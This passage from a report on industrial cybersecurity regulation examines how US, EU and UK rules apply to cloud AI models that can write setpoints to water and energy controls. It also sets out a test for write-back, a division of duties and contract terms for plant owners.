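The rule closest to the vendor's login at the water works applies to electricity companies. NERC's *CIP-003-9*, a reliability standard for companies that own or run the bulk grid, covers vendors' remote access to "low-impact" sites, whose loss would do less harm to the wider network. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023) reports that the US energy regulator FERC approved the standard in March 2023 for every bulk-grid facility in the continental United States. It took effect on 1 April 2026. In British Columbia it starts on 1 October 2027, according to WECC's *CIP-003-9 BC*.

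A company that lets vendors connect remotely must be able to tell when a vendor has access, disable that access, and detect malicious traffic on it. Simple methods are acceptable, and NERC lists unplugging an Ethernet cable as one way to disable access. The company must also permit only the traffic it considers necessary. Folkerth (2026) explains in *The Lighthouse*, a column from a regional body that oversees grid companies, that the company has to state what the traffic is for, not just name a port and a protocol.

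This rule would probably cover a cloud model that sets a wind farm's output, because the wording is not limited to human technicians. The standard does not define "vendor", and Folkerth advises companies to expect auditors to read the word broadly. If the rule applies, the owner would need a way to find and cut the provider's connection.

But the standard does not limit which commands a vendor may send, and the owner decides which traffic is necessary. Low-impact sites do not have to keep an inventory of their control systems or require a second login factor for remote users. A US wind farm could therefore comply even if its remote login required only a password, as it did at the Polish farms.

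### US water utilities

NERC's list of regulated companies includes no water utilities or factories. Since 2018, federal law has required water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to their computer systems, to prepare an emergency plan, and to certify to the EPA that they have done both. The law does not require them to fix the problems they find. A US water utility the size of the example plant, with about 35,000 customers, had to certify its latest assessment by 30 June 2026, four weeks before attackers began locking operators out of water controllers.

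In March 2023 the EPA tried to go further by telling states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, joined by the AWWA and another industry association, and a federal appeals court suspended the requirement. The EPA withdrew it that October. Some states have their own rules. New Jersey, for example, requires many of its water systems to have a cybersecurity programme.

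A US water utility is still responsible for the water it supplies. The federal limit on chlorine applies whether a technician, an intruder or an AI model raised the dose. In most states, then, a utility would not need approval to set up an insecure connection to its control system, but it would be responsible for the result.

### The EU's rules for owners and manufacturers

NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity, binds organisations in listed sectors, including energy, drinking water, cloud computing, managed IT services and some manufacturing. They must manage risks from their suppliers, control access to their systems and report significant incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be liable for failures. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and many missed the deadline.

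NIS2 has no special rule for AI, but a utility must manage the risk from a remote model with write-back like any other, because the model is part of the systems it uses to deliver its service. The main gap is small organisations, since the directive generally excludes those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover. A company that ran only the example plant could fall into this group, although national law may set a lower threshold.

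The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of connected products, including those outside the EU that sell there. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report severe incidents and any flaw that attackers are exploiting, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report. The Act's wider security requirements start in December 2027.

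The Act treats a manufacturer's remote processing as part of its product if the product could not perform one of its functions without it, but it generally does not cover stand-alone cloud services. If the water works bought its gateway and dosing model from one manufacturer as a single product, the Act would probably cover both. If it bought the gateway from one company and a dosing subscription from another, the Act would cover the gateway but probably not the model, even though the pump would receive the same setpoint.

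Responsibility for an incident can depend on its cause. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that in October 2026 attackers made fridges heat up in hundreds of French supermarkets, spoiling the food inside. France's cybersecurity agency first suggested a flaw in the refrigeration software, which the manufacturer would have had to report. The agency's director later told the French Senate that the main cause was systems left open to the internet without a firewall, with weak passwords on their administration pages. Those are mostly failures by whoever installed and ran the equipment.

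### AI as a safety component

The EU AI Act lists AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Their providers will have to manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and protect the systems against manipulation, including false inputs. Users will have to assign competent people to oversee the systems and monitor how they work.

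These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The delay was partly because companies lacked the technical standards that would turn the legal requirements into working procedures. HSF Kramer reports that the first such standard, on quality management, gained official recognition only in October 2026.

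Even after 2027, the Act's high-risk rules may not cover the dosing model. Under the 2024 text, a component can qualify as a safety component because of its purpose or because of what happens if it fails. A model that warns operators of dangerous chlorine levels has a safety purpose, but setting the dose is ordinary process control, and the dosing model's provider could argue that it has no such purpose. However, the model's failure could endanger customers' health, which also meets the definition. An owner with independent dose limits in the PLC could reply that a failure of the model alone would not endanger anyone.

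The explanatory part of the 2024 text favours the provider because it describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. Cooley notes that the 2026 amendments also clarify the Act's scope, so anyone relying on the older definition should check the amended one.

### Britain's current rules and its bill

In Britain, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services to take appropriate security measures and to report incidents that significantly disrupt the service. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* counts pump controls and internet-connected sensors in treatment plants among the systems a drinking water supplier has to protect. A remote model that writes to those controls should fall under the same duty. But the regulations apply only to water companies that supply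 at least 200,000 people, so a company that ran only the example plant would be too small to be covered.

Most factories are outside the regulations. A cyber attack shut Jaguar Land Rover's car plants for more than a month, and the regulations do not cover that sector.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the rules to some of the companies behind a remote model. It would cover data centres and medium and large managed service providers, and it would let regulators designate critical suppliers. A dosing provider that administers the gateways in its customers' plants might count as a managed service provider. A small provider would not be covered unless a regulator designated it. Operators would also have to report incidents that could have a significant impact, even if those incidents had not yet caused disruption.

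The bill passed the Commons in June 2026 and reached committee stage in the Lords in September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). In October the government proposed an amendment on AI incidents. Miller explains in *Cyber security* that the new clause would let the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller, whose company sells AI security, objects that nobody has to report a near miss, and that owners who never had oversight cannot lose it. It is also unclear whether a numerical dosing model would count as an agent.

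Most of the bill's new duties will start only after ministers consult industry and make further regulations. Until then, the 2018 rules still apply.

### Three suppliers and no complete picture

These laws divide responsibility for the connection among the companies involved. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the gateway's maker, NIS2 covers the utility, and the AI Act may eventually cover the model's provider. The SANS survey reported by Help Net Security found a similar split among suppliers, none of whom documents whether the combined system can send commands to the controls.

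This can happen without anyone being careless. At the water works, the AI company could truthfully write in its manual that the model publishes a recommended dose. The cloud host could write that its service delivers messages to every subscribed device, and the gateway's maker could write that an installer may choose which PLC values are writable. Someone who read all three manuals still would not know whether the recommended dose controls the pump, because that depends on what the installer chose.

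The AI Act would close part of this gap for high-risk systems. It requires the provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. But that agreement would cover what goes into the AI system, and might not cover the PLC at the other end of the connection.

The owner can check for write-back by having the provider send a dose of 1.6 mg/L instead of 1.5 while an engineer watches the setpoint in the PLC. If the setpoint changes, the system has write-back. The test is safe because the residual would rise only to 1.1 mg/L, below the alarm limit of 1.2, even if nobody changed the dose back.

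If nothing changes, the result is less conclusive because a temporary setting may have blocked the message. The engineer should also check the gateway's list of writable values. The owner should repeat the test whenever a supplier changes its software or settings.

### Who does what at the water works

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to agree on roles with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any integrator, partly to avoid confusion and disputes over liability after an incident. For the cloud model with write-back, the owner could divide the work like this:

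| Duty | Who does it | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Map the route from model to pump and test it | Owner's control engineer | A diagram and dated test results |
| Limit the gateway to one writable value | Vendor sets it, owner's engineer checks it | A copy of the gateway's settings |
| Protect the accounts that can issue a setpoint | AI provider | The root account and a list of logins |
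| Test and announce each new model version | AI provider | A version log and the right to refuse |
| Report outages and intrusions in the data centre | Cloud host, through the AI provider | Named contacts |
| Open and close the vendor's remote login | Operator on duty | A record of each session |
| Maintain the dose limits and local control | Owner's control engineer | Results of each drill |
| Disconnect the gateway in an emergency | Operator on duty | A printed plan |

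The owner should name a person and a deputy for each duty. The operator on shift needs the authority to disconnect the gateway without first asking the provider or a manager, because a bad dose can push the residual past the alarm limit in about half an hour.

### Contract terms

A contract can make voluntary advice binding between two companies. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest several terms that a plant owner can negotiate with vendors.

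Vendors should disclose which AI features their products contain and where the models run. The agencies also recommend asking for a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a product. At the water works, these disclosures would show whether a firmware update had added a gateway feature that depends on a cloud in another country.

The product should also work without constant access to the vendor's cloud, and the contract should specify for how long. A product that works through an hour without a connection may not work through 19 days, the length of time Anthropic's two models were unavailable.

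Operators should be able to switch AI features off. The switch has to work inside the plant. If it were in the provider's cloud console, operators could not use it during an outage, and someone who stole the provider's password could turn the features back on.

The agencies want AI vendors to tell customers when they find signs that a model can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, as well as when they find ordinary software flaws. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties might not cover such behavior, because a model that doses too little chlorine after storms may have no security flaw. If every contract included this requirement, a provider that saw the problem at one plant would have to warn the other 29. The agencies suggest no deadline, so the owner should set one.

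The agencies also recommend terms on where the vendor stores the plant's data and whether it may train models on them. Cloud contracts should state who handles access controls, incident response and audits. Some AI services also need a term on usage limits. HSF Kramer summarises a Canadian government warning that attackers can deliberately use up a customer's allowance, which would cut off the service. If the water works paid for a maintenance assistant by usage, the contract should state what happens when the allowance runs out.

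A contract doesn't stop an intruder, and suppliers' standard terms often cap what they will pay after a failure. A small utility may have little power to change those terms, although several utilities buying together would have more. If a provider won't say where its model runs or let operators switch it off, the owner can limit the service to giving advice, with no control over equipment.
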